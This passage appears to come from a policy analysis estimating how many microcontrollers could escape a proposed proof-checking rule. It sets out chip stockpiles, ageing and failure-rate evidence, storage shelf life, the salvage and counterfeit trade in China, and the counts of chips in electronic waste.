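A dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in late 2025 showed how thin carmakers' reserves were. That October, the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner's management. Nexperia then stopped sending silicon wafers to its plant in China, which handled final assembly and testing for most of its products, according to Tom's Hardware. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, not microcontrollers, but the same companies buy both, and a missing part worth a few cents can stop a production line.

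Carmakers learned on 10 October that Nexperia could no longer guarantee deliveries, according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage* (2025). On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that plants might stop within days, although Mercedes-Benz said the next day that it had enough chips for the short term (Transport Topics, 2025). According to World Auto Forum's *Automakers hunt high and low for chips as supply crisis worsens*, Honda had already halted a plant in Mexico, Nissan had enough chips until the first week of November, and a Brazilian official expected some factories in Brazil to stop in two to three weeks.

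Measured from 10 October, these reserves lasted about two and a half to six weeks. Some deliveries may have continued after the warning, in which case the reserves were smaller than this suggests. Beardsley (2025), in *European carmakers face Nexperia chip supply shock*, saw the episode as fresh evidence that the industry was struggling to build resilient supply chains, despite a much worse shortage four years earlier. If all device makers held two to six weeks' supply of microcontrollers, they would have roughly 1 to 2.5 billion in stock.

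### Buying ahead of a rule

These figures describe ordinary times. If a government announced that all chips made after a certain date would have to check proofs, people who wanted unchecked chips could start buying before then. The chip shortage gives some idea of how fast a reserve could grow. Chip factories ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the Commerce Department, but microcontroller shipments rose by only 12 percent in 2021. A similar increase today would produce 2.6 billion extra chips in a year.

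Factories would have little spare capacity for even that much now. Microchip reports longer waits for many of its products because of shortages at its outside manufacturers. Nexperia is "totally oversubscribed" as suppliers divert capacity to AI data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). A government or a rich company could still build a private reserve by outbidding other customers, but that would leave fewer chips for everyone else without adding to the total.

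With several years' notice, buyers could stockpile many more chips. Chipmakers respond to shortages by building factories. During the last shortage, they raised their annual investment from a previous peak of about $115 billion to nearly $150 billion in 2021. During a long transition period, some of each year's 22 billion or more new chips could go straight into storage.

### Discontinued parts and government reserves

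Old chips also remain in storage because some machines outlast the production of their parts. When a maker plans to discontinue a chip, it usually offers customers a *last-time buy*, a final chance to order as many as they expect to need. Texas Instruments will not discontinue a standard product that has had any sales in the past five years, or seven for car parts. In Altium's interview *Straight From the Source*, Rochester Electronics explains that many customers can't afford to buy enough chips in a last-time buy or have nowhere to store them.

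Rochester buys surplus and discontinued chips from their makers and sells them for years afterwards. Nexperia works with Rochester, according to Nexperia's *End of Life/ Excess Products*. In an announcement with Qorvo, another partner, Rochester put its stock at more than 15 billion devices of over 200,000 types, plus 12 billion unpackaged die. Rochester Electronics says more than 10 billion of the devices are parts that their original makers have discontinued.

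Rochester's fifteen billion devices equal eight months of the world's microcontroller production in number, but they include every kind of semiconductor, even diodes that cost less than a cent. The share of microcontrollers is unclear. LCSC's *Rochester Electronics*, a reseller's catalog, lists 174 microcontrollers, 115 rectifiers, and 67 driver and transceiver chips, but each entry can stand for a hundred chips or a million. If a tenth of the devices were microcontrollers, Rochester would have 1.5 billion of them.

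The stock averages about 75,000 devices per type. For a builder who wants identical chips, that may matter more than the total.

Makers keep some discontinued parts themselves. Microchip holds 175 days of inventory, of which 14 days are long-lived products that its suppliers no longer have the capacity to make. If every maker did the same, such stock would total about 800 million microcontrollers, which the estimate of 12 billion already includes.

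Government reserves are the hardest to estimate. Armed forces use equipment for decades, so they have good reason to store spare chips, but companies like Rochester probably hold some of their supply. The US Navy's aviation command has Rochester Electronics' *Company Profile* on its website. As a generous upper limit, if military equipment took 1 percent of all microcontrollers and governments had stored ten years' worth, they would have 2.2 billion.

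| Where the chips are | Microcontrollers (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in use or kept by their owners | 220 | 22 billion a year for ten years |
| Makers and distributors | 12 | Microchip's 200 days, applied to all |
| Device makers | 1 to 2.5 | Two to six weeks of purchases |
| Rochester Electronics | Up to 15 | All its devices, whatever their type |
| Governments | Up to 2.2 | Ten years of 1 percent of shipments |

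The last two rows are upper limits, and the actual numbers are probably much lower. Even at those limits, all the unused chips total about 32 billion, or a year and a half of production.

### Common mistakes in the count

Several mistakes can raise or lower the total by billions. One is counting processor cores instead of chips. A core is the part of a chip that carries out instructions, and a microcontroller can have more than one. Yole Group notes that designs for AI tasks are frequently multicore. If a quarter of the 22 billion chips had two cores and the rest had one, counting cores would give 27.5 billion. But a salvaged dual-core chip will usually control only one device.

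Ready-made radio modules can make a count too low or too high. Many sensors and meters contain one of these small circuit boards, which often has its own microcontroller in addition to the device's main one. India aims to install 250 million smart meters by 2027. If each has a main microcontroller and another in its radio module, the meters will contain 500 million microcontrollers, and counting one per meter would miss half of them. Adding module sales to chip sales would count the modules' microcontrollers twice, because chip companies' shipment figures already include those sold to module makers.

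Chips in warehouses can also be counted twice. Makers generally record a shipment when a chip leaves for a distributor or a device maker, so the 22 billion a year already includes the chips on those companies' shelves. If the assumed ten years start at shipment, adding those chips to the installed base double-counts them. The makers' own inventory is not included in the 22 billion because it hasn't shipped yet.

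Most of the 220 billion chips are unavailable because they are inside things in use, such as cars, boilers and hospital equipment, and the owners will not take them apart for a chip worth a dollar. If builders could get one in a hundred, these devices would provide 2.2 billion chips of thousands of types. Makers and distributors have about five times that number in their warehouses, new and sorted by part number.

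## How long microcontrollers keep working

A chip in a warehouse or an old boiler adds to the supply only if it still works when someone wants it. Current slowly damages the transistors and wires while the chip is on. The electric charge that stores the program leaks away whether the chip is on or off. Air and heat change the surface of a stored chip's metal pins, which can make the chip hard to solder.

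None of this is likely to ruin more than a small share of microcontrollers within 20 years. The evidence is good for chips in clean warehouses, fair for chips in use, and weak for chips in damp sheds and scrapyards.

### How use wears a chip out

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on a small electrode, the gate, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. A very thin layer of oxide insulates the gate from the silicon. *Accurate Quantitative Physics-of-Failure Approach to Integrated Circuit Reliability*, by Wyrwas, Condra and Hava, describes four main ways chips wear out.

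*Electromigration* damages the wires. Moving electrons push metal atoms, which leaves gaps in one part of a wire and bumps in another, and a large enough gap cuts the connection. The other three mechanisms damage the transistors. In *oxide breakdown*, defects build up in the insulating oxide layer until they form a path through it. Current leaking through this path can then heat the spot until the insulator fails completely, according to *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL* (2024). *Hot-carrier damage* happens when a strong electric field speeds up electrons enough that some enter the oxide. In *bias-temperature instability*, holding a voltage on the gate, especially at high temperature, creates defects that trap charge.

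Hot-carrier damage and bias-temperature instability rarely kill a transistor outright. They raise its threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it switches on, and this makes it slower. The current through a switched-on transistor is roughly:

*I* = ½ *μC*(*W*/*L*)(*V* − *V*ₜ)²

Here *V* is the supply voltage and *V*ₜ the threshold. The design fixes the width *W*, length *L* and oxide capacitance *C*, but *μ*, which measures how easily charge moves through the silicon, can fall with age. If the supply is 1.8 volts and wear raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 volts, the current falls by 7.5 percent, so the transistor takes about 8 percent longer to charge the next one. If the delays along a path add up to more than one tick of the chip's clock, the chip calculates with old values and makes errors.

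Makers allow for this by selling chips at a lower speed than they can reach when new. If a chip could run at 90 megahertz and its maker rates it for 72, it can lose a fifth of its speed to wear before it makes errors at the rated speed. In *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows*, Lanzieri, Kral and colleagues (2026) developed a way for a microcontroller to measure how much of this margin it has left. The chip repeats a test program at increasing clock speeds until it gets wrong answers. They tried this on eight STM32F103 chips, using heat as a stand-in for ageing. Heating the chips from 20 to 80°C lowered their highest error-free speed by up to 13.8 percent.

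A worn chip can often still do useful work at a lower speed. In an earlier experiment mentioned in the same paper, radiation damage left microcontrollers unable to run at their rated speed, but they still worked with a slower clock. The lower speed would make little difference in a pump controller.

### Why older designs usually have more margin

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or *process node*, after a feature size. The STM32F103 is a 130-nanometer chip, which is large by current standards. As transistors shrank, their oxide thinned faster than the voltage across it fell, so the electric field in the oxide grew stronger. The wires also became thinner and carried more current for their size. Wyrwas and colleagues modeled one type of processor at five nodes and found that its failure rate rose as the features shrank from 350 to 90 nanometers. Better metals for the wires, introduced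 at around 180 nanometers, offset part of the effect.

Slides by the testing firm DfR Solutions, *Reliability of State-of-the-Art Digital Electronics*, show a similar trend in computer processors, with a failure rate more than twice as high at 65 nanometers as at 90. The firm also ran ten computers with 22-nanometer Intel processors faster than Intel intended, some in the heat and some at −25°C. After five months, 80 percent of the cold ones were unstable and worked only at half their normal speed. Cold worsens hot-carrier damage but not the other kinds of wear. But the firm deliberately overloaded the fastest chips of their day, and a washing machine strains its controller far less.

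Heat and workload can matter as much as the node. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that transistors degrade faster when they spend more of their time under voltage. A thermostat chip that sleeps between readings should therefore age slowly. Chips in cars are under more stress. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts their expected life at over 15 years but reports that they are ageing much faster than expected in hot climates.

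### Wear in microcontrollers that people have used

A microcontroller's working memory shows signs of wear long before anything fails. When the power comes on, tiny differences between the two halves of each memory cell determine whether it starts as a 0 or a 1. Use weakens one half more than the other, which changes the pattern of 0s and 1s at startup.

In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) read these patterns from 154 STM32 boards that researchers had each used for a total of 2 to 18 months at a public test facility in France. The changes were so subtle that the team needed machine learning to estimate a board's hours of use, and the estimates were still off by 24 percent on average.

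Some chips at the same facility date from January 2012 and were still in service about a decade later, according to *PUF for the Commons* (2023). However, most of the facility's boards had run experiments for only 2,500 to 8,000 hours, less than a year. This shows that a chip can still work after ten years on a circuit board, but not that it can run nonstop for that long.

*Silicon Dating* (2020) covers a longer period. Its researchers artificially aged six MSP430G2553 chips, the cheap part with 512 bytes of working memory, by the equivalent of five years. Most of the measurable change in memory came in the first three or four months, and then the rate of change fell sharply. If the chip's other transistors age the same way, a five-year-old chip has already undergone most of the slowing that will occur in its first ten years.

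### What a failure rate means

Engineers measure random failures in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation, added up over all the chips in use. If the rate stays constant, the share of chips that fail in *t* hours is:

share failed = 1 − e^(−FIT × *t* ÷ 10⁹)

Twenty years of continuous power is 175,200 hours. At 10 FIT, the exponent is 0.00175, so about 0.18 percent of the chips fail.

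The same rate corresponds to an average of 100 million hours between failures, or about 11,400 years. No chip will last that long. A FIT rate applies only to the middle of a chip's life, after defective chips have failed and before wear sets in, so a very low rate is little help in predicting when a chip will wear out. Engineers call the full pattern of failures over time a *bathtub curve*, because failures are common at the start, rare for a long time and common again at the end.

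### How makers calculate their rates

Makers test chips at high temperature because they cannot wait 20 years for a result. In a standard test, 231 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and typically none fails. Makers usually assume that this wears chips out about 78 times as fast as running at 55°C, so the test is equivalent to about 18 million hours of normal use, summed across the chips.

Zero failures cannot prove a rate of zero. Makers instead calculate an upper limit, usually at 60 percent confidence. If the true rate were high enough to cause 0.916 failures on average in such a test, there would still be a 40 percent chance of seeing none. The limit is therefore:

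0.916 ÷ 18 million hours ≈ 51 FIT

This number depends on how many chips the maker tested, and would be the same for an excellent chip and a fairly good one. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* warns that small samples make the rate artificially high. In *MTBF or FIT Value*, a thread on STMicroelectronics' forum, an employee gives 16.9 FIT for one family of processors but less than 4.4 for all products made with the same technology. Neither group had any failures, and the second figure is lower only because it is based on more tests.

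Pooling tests can lower the calculated failure rate much further. NXP's *C55FG Family FIT Summary* (2017) combines results from more than 15,000 car chips, many of which ran for only 48 hours. None failed, and the calculated rates at 70°C are between 0.21 and 0.62 FIT. NXP also counts the higher test voltage as extra ageing, which lowers the rates again.

Renesas' *Semiconductor Reliability Report* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.004 FIT at 55°C for its RX66T microcontroller. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 230 billion hours of equivalent use with no failures. The report lists the usual test of 231 chips, which provides 18 million of those hours, but does not explain where the rest come from, so the figure should carry little weight in an estimate.

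Renesas also publishes multipliers for how temperature affects failure rates. Compared with 55°C, its chips should fail about a third as often at 40°C, 8 times as often at 85°C and 35 times as often at 110°C. By this measure, a chip beside a hot engine can age as much in a year as a chip in a cool room does in decades.

### What customers sent back

Records of real failures are rarer than test results, and they show higher failure rates. Wyrwas and colleagues studied a Motorola database of communication equipment shipped between 2002 and 2009. About 9,200 of the products contained the same microcontroller model, running around the clock. Customers had 96 of them replaced over a total of 595,412 months of operation. Dividing replacements by operating time gives 220 FIT, and a fuller statistical analysis gives 293, with a range of 247 to 350. Both are several times the 51 FIT from the standard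 test.

| Evidence | Failure rate (FIT) | Share failing in 20 powered years |
|---|---|---|
| NXP, pooled tests at 70°C, highest result | 0.62 | 0.01% |
| Example rate | 10 | 0.18% |
| Standard test with no failures | 51 | 0.9% |
| Motorola returns, fuller analysis | 293 | 5% |
| Motorola returns, top of the range | 350 | 6% |

Wyrwas and colleagues conclude that the standard test is misleading. Their argument is good, because heat does not speed up hot-carrier damage and a hot test can therefore miss it. But Wyrwas worked for DfR Solutions, which developed rival prediction software, and they present the Motorola data as evidence that the software works.

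Part of the gap may come from counting different chips. Becky, an NXP employee, wrote on the company's support forum that its failure rate in the field was far below 1 FIT. That figure excludes chips destroyed by static or excess voltage, as well as returned chips in which NXP found no fault. It also assumes that a car runs for an hour and a half a day. The Motorola figure counts chips that customers had replaced, which could include some destroyed by power surges and some that still worked.

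The Motorola figure is the safer choice for estimating a supply of old chips because it includes chips destroyed by surges, which are lost to the supply just as worn-out chips are. At 293 FIT, the failure rate is still low. If all 220 billion microcontrollers in devices ran nonstop and failed at that rate, about 560 million would fail each year. If devices last ten years, owners would discard about 22 billion microcontrollers a year, roughly 40 times as many as would fail.

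The main gap in this evidence is data on long-term use. The Motorola chips failed at a steady rate with no sign of wearing out, but they had been running for only about five years on average. A 25-year-old chip from a machine that was always on could be near the steep end of the bathtub curve, where wear makes failures more frequent, while one from a garage door opener, which works for a few minutes a day, has hardly begun to wear.

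### How long a chip keeps its program

Flash memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny piece of conductor surrounded by insulation. The charge slowly leaks out, and once enough is gone, the chip misreads the bit. A single wrong bit can crash a program. *Data retention* is how long the memory keeps its contents without being rewritten.

Leakage depends strongly on temperature. Engineers describe this with the Arrhenius equation, which chemists first used for the speed of reactions:

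acceleration = e^[(*E* ÷ *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and *E* is the activation energy, which sets how strongly the process responds to heat. Texas Instruments' *Understanding MSP430 Flash Data Retention* (2008) uses 0.6 electronvolts for its MSP430 microcontrollers. Going from 25°C (298 K) to 50°C (323 K) gives:

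e^[(0.6 ÷ 0.0000862) × (1/298 − 1/323)] ≈ e^1.81 ≈ 6.1

Stored data therefore ages about six times as fast at 50°C as at 25°C. A chip that keeps its program for 100 years at 25°C would keep it for about 16 years at 50°C.

Texas Instruments got the 100-year figure by baking chips at 170°C for 420 hours. By the same equation, chips age 2,085 times as fast at that temperature as at room temperature, so 420 hours is equivalent to 100 years. The company then baked the same type of memory at 250°C for 500 hours, which is equivalent to a much longer time at room temperature.

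| Constant temperature | Retention from the 170°C bake (years) | Retention from the 250°C bake (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 100 | 1,315 |
| 50°C | 16 | 216 |
| 85°C | 2 | 26 |
| 105°C | 0.7 | 9.4 |

The columns differ so much because each bake shows only a minimum retention time, and the harsher bake showed a longer minimum for the same memory. Texas Instruments (2006) calls 100 years "extremely conservative" and notes that all vendors specify it anyway.

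Real devices also spend only part of the day hot. In the company's example, a chip spends 5 hours a day at 50°C and 19 at 25°C. The 5 hot hours age the data as much as 30 hours at 25°C would, so the data ages by 49 hours a day, about twice as fast as at a constant 25°C. Even with the cautious figure, the program would last around 50 years.

These figures all assume that the activation energy is 0.6 electronvolts at every temperature from the bake down to room temperature. If it were 0.5, the bake at 170°C would guarantee only 28 years at room temperature. Nobody has observed a flash microcontroller for a century, so the figure of 1,315 years is best read as a sign that data retention at room temperature is not a practical problem.

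### Why a faded program matters little for reuse

Anyone who puts an old chip in a new device will load a new program, which restarts the period over which the memory retains its data. Texas Instruments (2006) explains that a device can also do this itself by copying each block of its memory elsewhere, erasing the block and writing the contents back. At 50°C, one rewrite every 16 years would be enough. The memory tolerates about 100,000 rewrites, so in theory it could retain its data for 1.6 million years.

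The limit on rewrites still applies to the few chips that have recorded data constantly. A device that saved a reading to the same block of an ATmega328P's flash every hour would use up that block's 10,000 rewrites in about 14 months. Repeated writing also damages the insulation, which makes later leaks more likely.

Fading matters more to someone who wants to keep a device's existing program. If a smuggler stored finished flight controllers in a hot attic for 30 years, some might lose their programs, and the smuggler could not repair them without a copy of the software and a way to load it. Some chips also keep factory data, such as corrections for their sensors, in the same kind of memory. If those values faded, a reprogrammed chip might measure temperature or voltage less accurately.

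### What happens on the shelf

An unused chip has no current wearing it out, so the main worry is whether solder will still stick to its pins. Oxygen forms a film on the metal that solder does not stick to well. The plastic package also absorbs water from the air, and the heat of soldering can turn that water to steam and crack the package.

For years, buyers considered chips suspect because of their age alone. Until 1995, the US military required new electrical tests for chips more than three years old. It now forbids age limits in its orders. Madsen (2008), in *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, reported that the industry was still sending large numbers of chips to recyclers only because they had been stored for two years.

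Madsen, writing for Texas Instruments, examined 20 products stored in warehouses for 2 to 17 years. The warehouses had no climate control but stayed below 40°C and 90 percent humidity. He inspected the pins under microscopes, opened packages to look at the silicon, and heated chips as soldering would. He found no damage that would make the products unreliable and concluded that their shelf life was more than 15 years.

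This sample supports that conclusion only weakly, because only one of the 20 products was more than ten years old. The study also focused on pins plated with nickel, palladium and gold, which resist corrosion, and left out pins with a common tin finish.

The company's larger 2020 study filled most of these gaps. In *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, Smith, Lange and colleagues tested 56 batches that had been stored for 10 to 21 years, some with tin finishes up to 20 years old. They soldered 5 to 10 chips from each batch, 483 in all, and none failed. If the samples were typical, probably fewer than 0.6 percent of chips have soldering problems. Texas Instruments decided to drop its limits on storage time.

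Three of the 56 batches were microcontrollers: two types of radio chip, 10 and 11 years old, and an 18-year-old chip for precise measurements. Together they made up only 18 of the 483 chips, but pins and packages are much the same on other kinds of chip. The conditions were also milder than in Madsen's study, at below 30°C and 80 percent humidity.

Rochester Electronics' *The Effects of Long-Term Storage on Solderability of Semiconductor Components* reports a test closer to normal production. Rochester randomly picked chips that were 3 to 16 years old, from 57 production dates, and paid an outside manufacturer to assemble 20 circuit boards, each with one chip from every date. X-rays and optical inspection found no defects in the solder joints, but the paper does not report whether the chips worked.

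Texas Instruments and Rochester both sell chips from storage, so they benefit when customers trust old stock. Rochester's use of an outside manufacturer makes the result more credible, but Rochester still chose the test and published it.

### Evidence from a firm that does not sell chips

Arnold, Tulkoff and Caswell of DfR Solutions, which sells testing and advice, got less reassuring results in *Solderability after Long-Term Storage*. They examined tin-plated parts from three reels, one of chips and two of power transistors, stored for up to five years. They dipped the pins in molten solder and measured how strongly it clung. Of nine parts, six missed at least one of the stricter industry limits, and one of those six also missed the looser limits.

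They then held more parts over boiling water, counting each day as a year of storage. Most of the transistors did badly after half a day. The chips declined more slowly, but began to fail the stricter limits after a day.

Age alone did not explain how well the parts soldered, since transistors made in 2000 did better than the same model from 2003. A stronger flux, the chemical that cleans metal during soldering, greatly improved one of the parts that had soldered poorly, suggesting that a surface film was the cause. Tin can also react with the copper underneath, and flux cannot undo that. Heat speeds up this reaction, so Arnold and colleagues regard temperature as the most important thing to control in storage.

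These results seem to conflict with those from Texas Instruments, where 20-year-old tin-plated chips soldered perfectly. One test measured the force of the clinging solder, which is stricter than the other's visual check of the joint. Plating quality probably differed too, and nine parts are too few to estimate a failure rate. Together, the results suggest that most well-stored chips remain usable for 15 to 20 years but some batches go bad much sooner, so a buyer would need to test a few chips from each batch.

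Tin can also grow *whiskers*, thin metal hairs up to 10 millimeters long that can connect two pins and short-circuit them. Age does not predict this problem. Rochester, citing NASA, says whiskers may appear within seconds or only after years, and that no single explanation for them is accepted.

All of these studies used chips kept indoors in their original packaging. None tested chips exposed to rain, salt and dirt, as they would be in a leaking shed or a scrap heap. The figures therefore apply much better to the roughly 12 billion unused chips at makers and distributors than to chips in waste.

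### Which part of a device fails first

In portable devices, the battery usually fails first. Rechargeable cells lose much of their capacity within several hundred charges, and many owners then replace the whole device. In mains-powered equipment, engineers often suspect the electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the power supply and contain a liquid that slowly dries out. By a common rule of thumb, their life doubles for every 10°C drop in temperature, so a capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105°C would last 64,000 hours, or about seven years, at 55°C. Connectors also corrode or work loose, and solder joints crack as boards heat up and cool down.

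Some failure records do not fit this picture. In the family of telecommunication products that DfR Solutions studied, chips made up 21 percent of the failed parts and transistors 19 percent, while capacitors made up only 1 percent. KLA's *Process Watch* describes semiconductors as the biggest item on carmakers' lists of failures. KLA sells equipment for inspecting chips, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but chips also made up a large share of the failures in the DfR study.

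However, "semiconductors" includes many chips besides microcontrollers. KLA assumes that an average car has 5,000 chips, most of them other types. Memory chips in the Motorola equipment failed at 415 to 821 FIT, well above the microcontroller's 220 by the same simple calculation. The Motorola records also cover only seven years, and capacitors usually take longer than that to dry out.

A dead device is therefore a poor guide to whether its microcontroller still works. Suppose a router's power supply fails after ten years. At 293 FIT, the chance that random failure has also killed the microcontroller is about 2.5 percent, even if the router ran continuously.

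## What large-scale salvage has achieved

Most discarded devices therefore still contain a working microcontroller. A builder can use it only if someone collects the device, removes and tests the chip, and sells it at a price the builder will pay. A new one costs about a dollar. People have salvaged all kinds of chips this way for decades, mainly in southern China. Few of them publish figures, so most outside knowledge of the trade comes from investigations into the sale of used chips as new, which is only one part of it.

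### The Senate investigation

In March 2011 the US Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating counterfeit parts in military equipment. It held a hearing that November and published its findings in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. The committee used the Defense Department's definition, under which a counterfeit can be an outright fake or a genuine used part made to look new.

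At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee’s Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts* (2011), the committee's chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said that staff had asked large defense contractors and some of their testing companies to list the suspect parts they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), these cases came from 2009 and 2010 and covered more than a million parts. The staff then chose about 100 cases and traced the parts back through their sellers. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China, and nearly all the others led to places known for reselling Chinese parts.

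In one case, transistors in the night-vision system of a Navy helicopter had passed through six companies, including distributors in Britain and California, after leaving a seller in Shenzhen. A company in Massachusetts then sent them to an American recycler as scrap, in a 72-pound lot of surplus parts. The recycler thought they were in their original packaging and sold them as new.

Levin said that much of the raw material for counterfeits was electronic waste from the United States and other countries. In the city of Shantou, workers took the waste apart by hand, cleaned the chips and gave many of them new markings. Traders then sold the chips online or in the markets of Shenzhen, about 300 kilometers away.

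Thomas Sharpe, whose company supplies parts to defense contractors, had visited both cities in July 2008. In Shantou he saw scrap piled outside buildings across large areas of the town, women and children sorting chips on the sidewalks, and bins of expensive brand-name chips waiting for processing. China refused to let the committee's staff in, so the committee relied on visitors like Sharpe, press reports and the contractors' purchase records.

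Some sellers could fill large orders. By the time of the hearing, one Shenzhen company had sold more than 28,000 parts to divisions of the contractor L-3 Communications, which had identified at least 14,000 of them as suspect. According to ChinaFile's *China Top Source Counterfeit US Military Electronics*, the 2012 report mentions about 84,000 suspect parts from a single Shenzhen company. If they had all been the same microcontroller, they could have run that many small devices.

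### What the million parts leave out

A million parts in two years is tiny compared with the chip industry's output, which is now a million microcontrollers about every 24 minutes. But the committee did not try to measure the whole trade. It asked only some of the military's suppliers, and they could report only the parts they had caught. People from the defense and computer industries who had advised the committee said in Roll Call's *E-Waste Export Policy Key to Stopping Electronics Counterfeits and Protecting Military Readiness* (2014) that the 1,800 cases were only a small part of the problem.

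The committee's total also mixes microcontrollers with transistors, memory chips and other parts. Some of these parts may never have been in a device. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026), a talk on 20 years of research into counterfeits, lists chip factories' rejects as another raw material for counterfeits, and one of its examples of a fake chip appears to be such a reject. The committee's investigation is good evidence that people can salvage chips in the tens of thousands and sell them around the world, but it can't be used to estimate how many microcontrollers they salvage.

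Estimates of the whole trade in counterfeits are much less reliable. Brian Toohey, then president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the committee that counterfeits cost American chipmakers more than $7.5 billion a year. The association's members lose money when customers buy used chips instead of new ones, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure.

Even if the $7.5 billion is right, the number of chips it implies depends heavily on the price per chip. Toohey's (2011) written testimony in *Counterfeit Semiconductors* describes a Florida company that took in nearly $16 million over about three years by importing nearly 60,000 counterfeit chips and selling them as military grade, or about $270 per chip. At this price, $7.5 billion in lost sales would mean 28 million counterfeits a year, while at $1.06, the average price of a microcontroller, it would mean 7 billion.

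### Selling used chips as used

Many traders are open about selling used chips. Minter (2016), in *Why the counterfeiting argument is counterproductive*, describes Huaqiangbei, a district of Shenzhen where stalls sell nearly every electronic part of the previous 20 years in bulk. One stall owner told Minter that the used chips on display came from computers in internet cafés. China had 146,000 of these cafés in 2015. They are a good source of matching chips because a café usually buys many identical computers and replaces them together.

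Minter, a journalist who writes about the scrap trade, argues that reusing a chip is good for the environment and becomes fraud only when a seller passes it off as new. Sharpe found a similar attitude in Shantou, where people told him they were putting perfectly good products back to use. But a stallholder may sell a used chip honestly to a dealer who then sells it as new to someone abroad.

A builder trying to avoid a proof-checking rule would have no reason to insist on new chips. Used chips sold honestly would suit the builder better than counterfeits, because a chip with its original markings is easier to identify and has been handled less roughly. Counterfeit statistics leave out these honest sales, so they could greatly understate the supply of used chips.

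The source of the chips has also changed. According to Minter, most of the used equipment in Huaqiangbei came from rich countries in the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 more of it came from Chinese consumers, who had begun to throw away large numbers of computers and phones. He concluded that a proposed American ban on exporting broken electronics would hardly affect the supply of used parts.

### The trade since 2012

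The relabeling business still existed in late 2025, when police in Shenzhen broke up an operation that had put new markings on discarded chips and sold them as premium imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police bust chip counterfeiting outfit in China*. The sellers used shell companies that posed as agents of Infineon, Texas Instruments and other Western chipmakers, and reportedly targeted carmakers and makers of industrial controls. The investigation took four months and led to at least one arrest, but the police did not say how many chips were involved. The article describes the brands mainly as makers of power chips and other analog parts, so the case is not direct evidence about microcontrollers.

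Trade restrictions may have made the business more profitable. Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese buyers turned to counterfeits after struggling to get chips from Europe and the United States. The same could happen under a proof-checking rule, which would make old chips scarcer and so more valuable.

ERAI is a company that collects reports of fake and faulty parts. Its *2025 Annual Report*, by Akhoundov, counts 748 parts reported in 2025, 29 percent fewer than in 2024. Most of the fall came from an unusual batch of 248 fan assemblies that the US government reported in 2024. Without them, the decline was 7.4 percent. A report can cover one chip or thousands, and companies choose whether to file one, so a fall in reports does not mean that fewer used chips are on sale.

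The figures are more useful for showing which parts counterfeiters choose. Processors were among the four most reported types in 2025, along with memory, analog and programmable logic chips. Obsolete parts made up 60 percent of the total. People who need a discontinued chip for repairs have few places to buy it and may pay far more than its original price.

Counterfeiters generally prefer expensive chips, according to SMT007 Magazine, because they have plenty of scrap boards and can earn more from each chip they relabel. By this standard, an ordinary microcontroller is a poor target. But scarcity can evidently make even very cheap parts worth faking, since the part most often reported as counterfeit in 2019 was a cheap capacitor, after a worldwide capacitor shortage the year before.

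### How many chips are in electronic waste

The United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* estimates that people threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2022. Only 22 percent, about 14 million tonnes, went through documented collection and recycling. Another 18 million tonnes ended up with handlers in poorer countries with little infrastructure for managing it, and 14 million tonnes went out with ordinary rubbish, most likely to landfill, according to UN figures repeated in SMT007 Magazine (2024). People in richer countries collected the remaining 16 million tonnes outside the documented system.

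To turn tonnes into chips, suppose that the average discarded device weighs 5 kilograms and contains one microcontroller. The 5 kilograms is a guess that has to cover both electric toothbrushes and refrigerators. Then:

62 billion kg ÷ 5 kg ≈ 12 billion microcontrollers a year

| What happened to the waste | Tonnes (millions) | Microcontrollers (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Documented collection and recycling | 14 | 2.8 |
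| Other collection in richer countries | 16 | 3.2 |
| Handling in poorer countries | 18 | 3.6 |
| Disposal with ordinary rubbish | 14 | 2.8 |

The estimate of the installed base implies a higher figure. If owners keep each of the 220 billion chips for ten years, they discard about 22 billion a year. The two estimates would roughly agree if the average discarded device were lighter, since at 3 kilograms per device the waste would contain 21 billion chips. The UN total also leaves out cars, which contain dozens of microcontrollers each. An estimate of 10 to 25 billion chips discarded a year seems reasonable.

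Salvagers can reach only some of these chips. Modern recycling plants usually shred equipment to recover metals, which destroys the chips, and chips in a landfill are hard to find and probably wet. Most of the rest are in the middle two rows of the table, which total 6.8 billion. The table counts China among the richer countries, so their figures include the waste that supplies Shantou and similar places. If workers saved one in 20 of these microcontrollers and 85 percent of those worked, they would supply about 290 million a year. That would be hundreds of times the number of suspect parts of all kinds in the Senate investigation, but little more than 1 percent of new production.

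Exports are harder to estimate. According to the same SMT007 Magazine article, 50 to 80 percent of waste collected for recycling goes to developing countries, with China receiving the most. This is hard to reconcile with Minter's account that Chinese waste had been replacing imports since about 2008. Versions of the 50 to 80 percent figure have also circulated since the early 2000s, so it is a poor guide to the trade today.

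### The washing-machine story

In April 2022, during the global chip shortage, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, told investors that a very large industrial conglomerate was buying washing machines to take out their chips and put them in its own industrial equipment.

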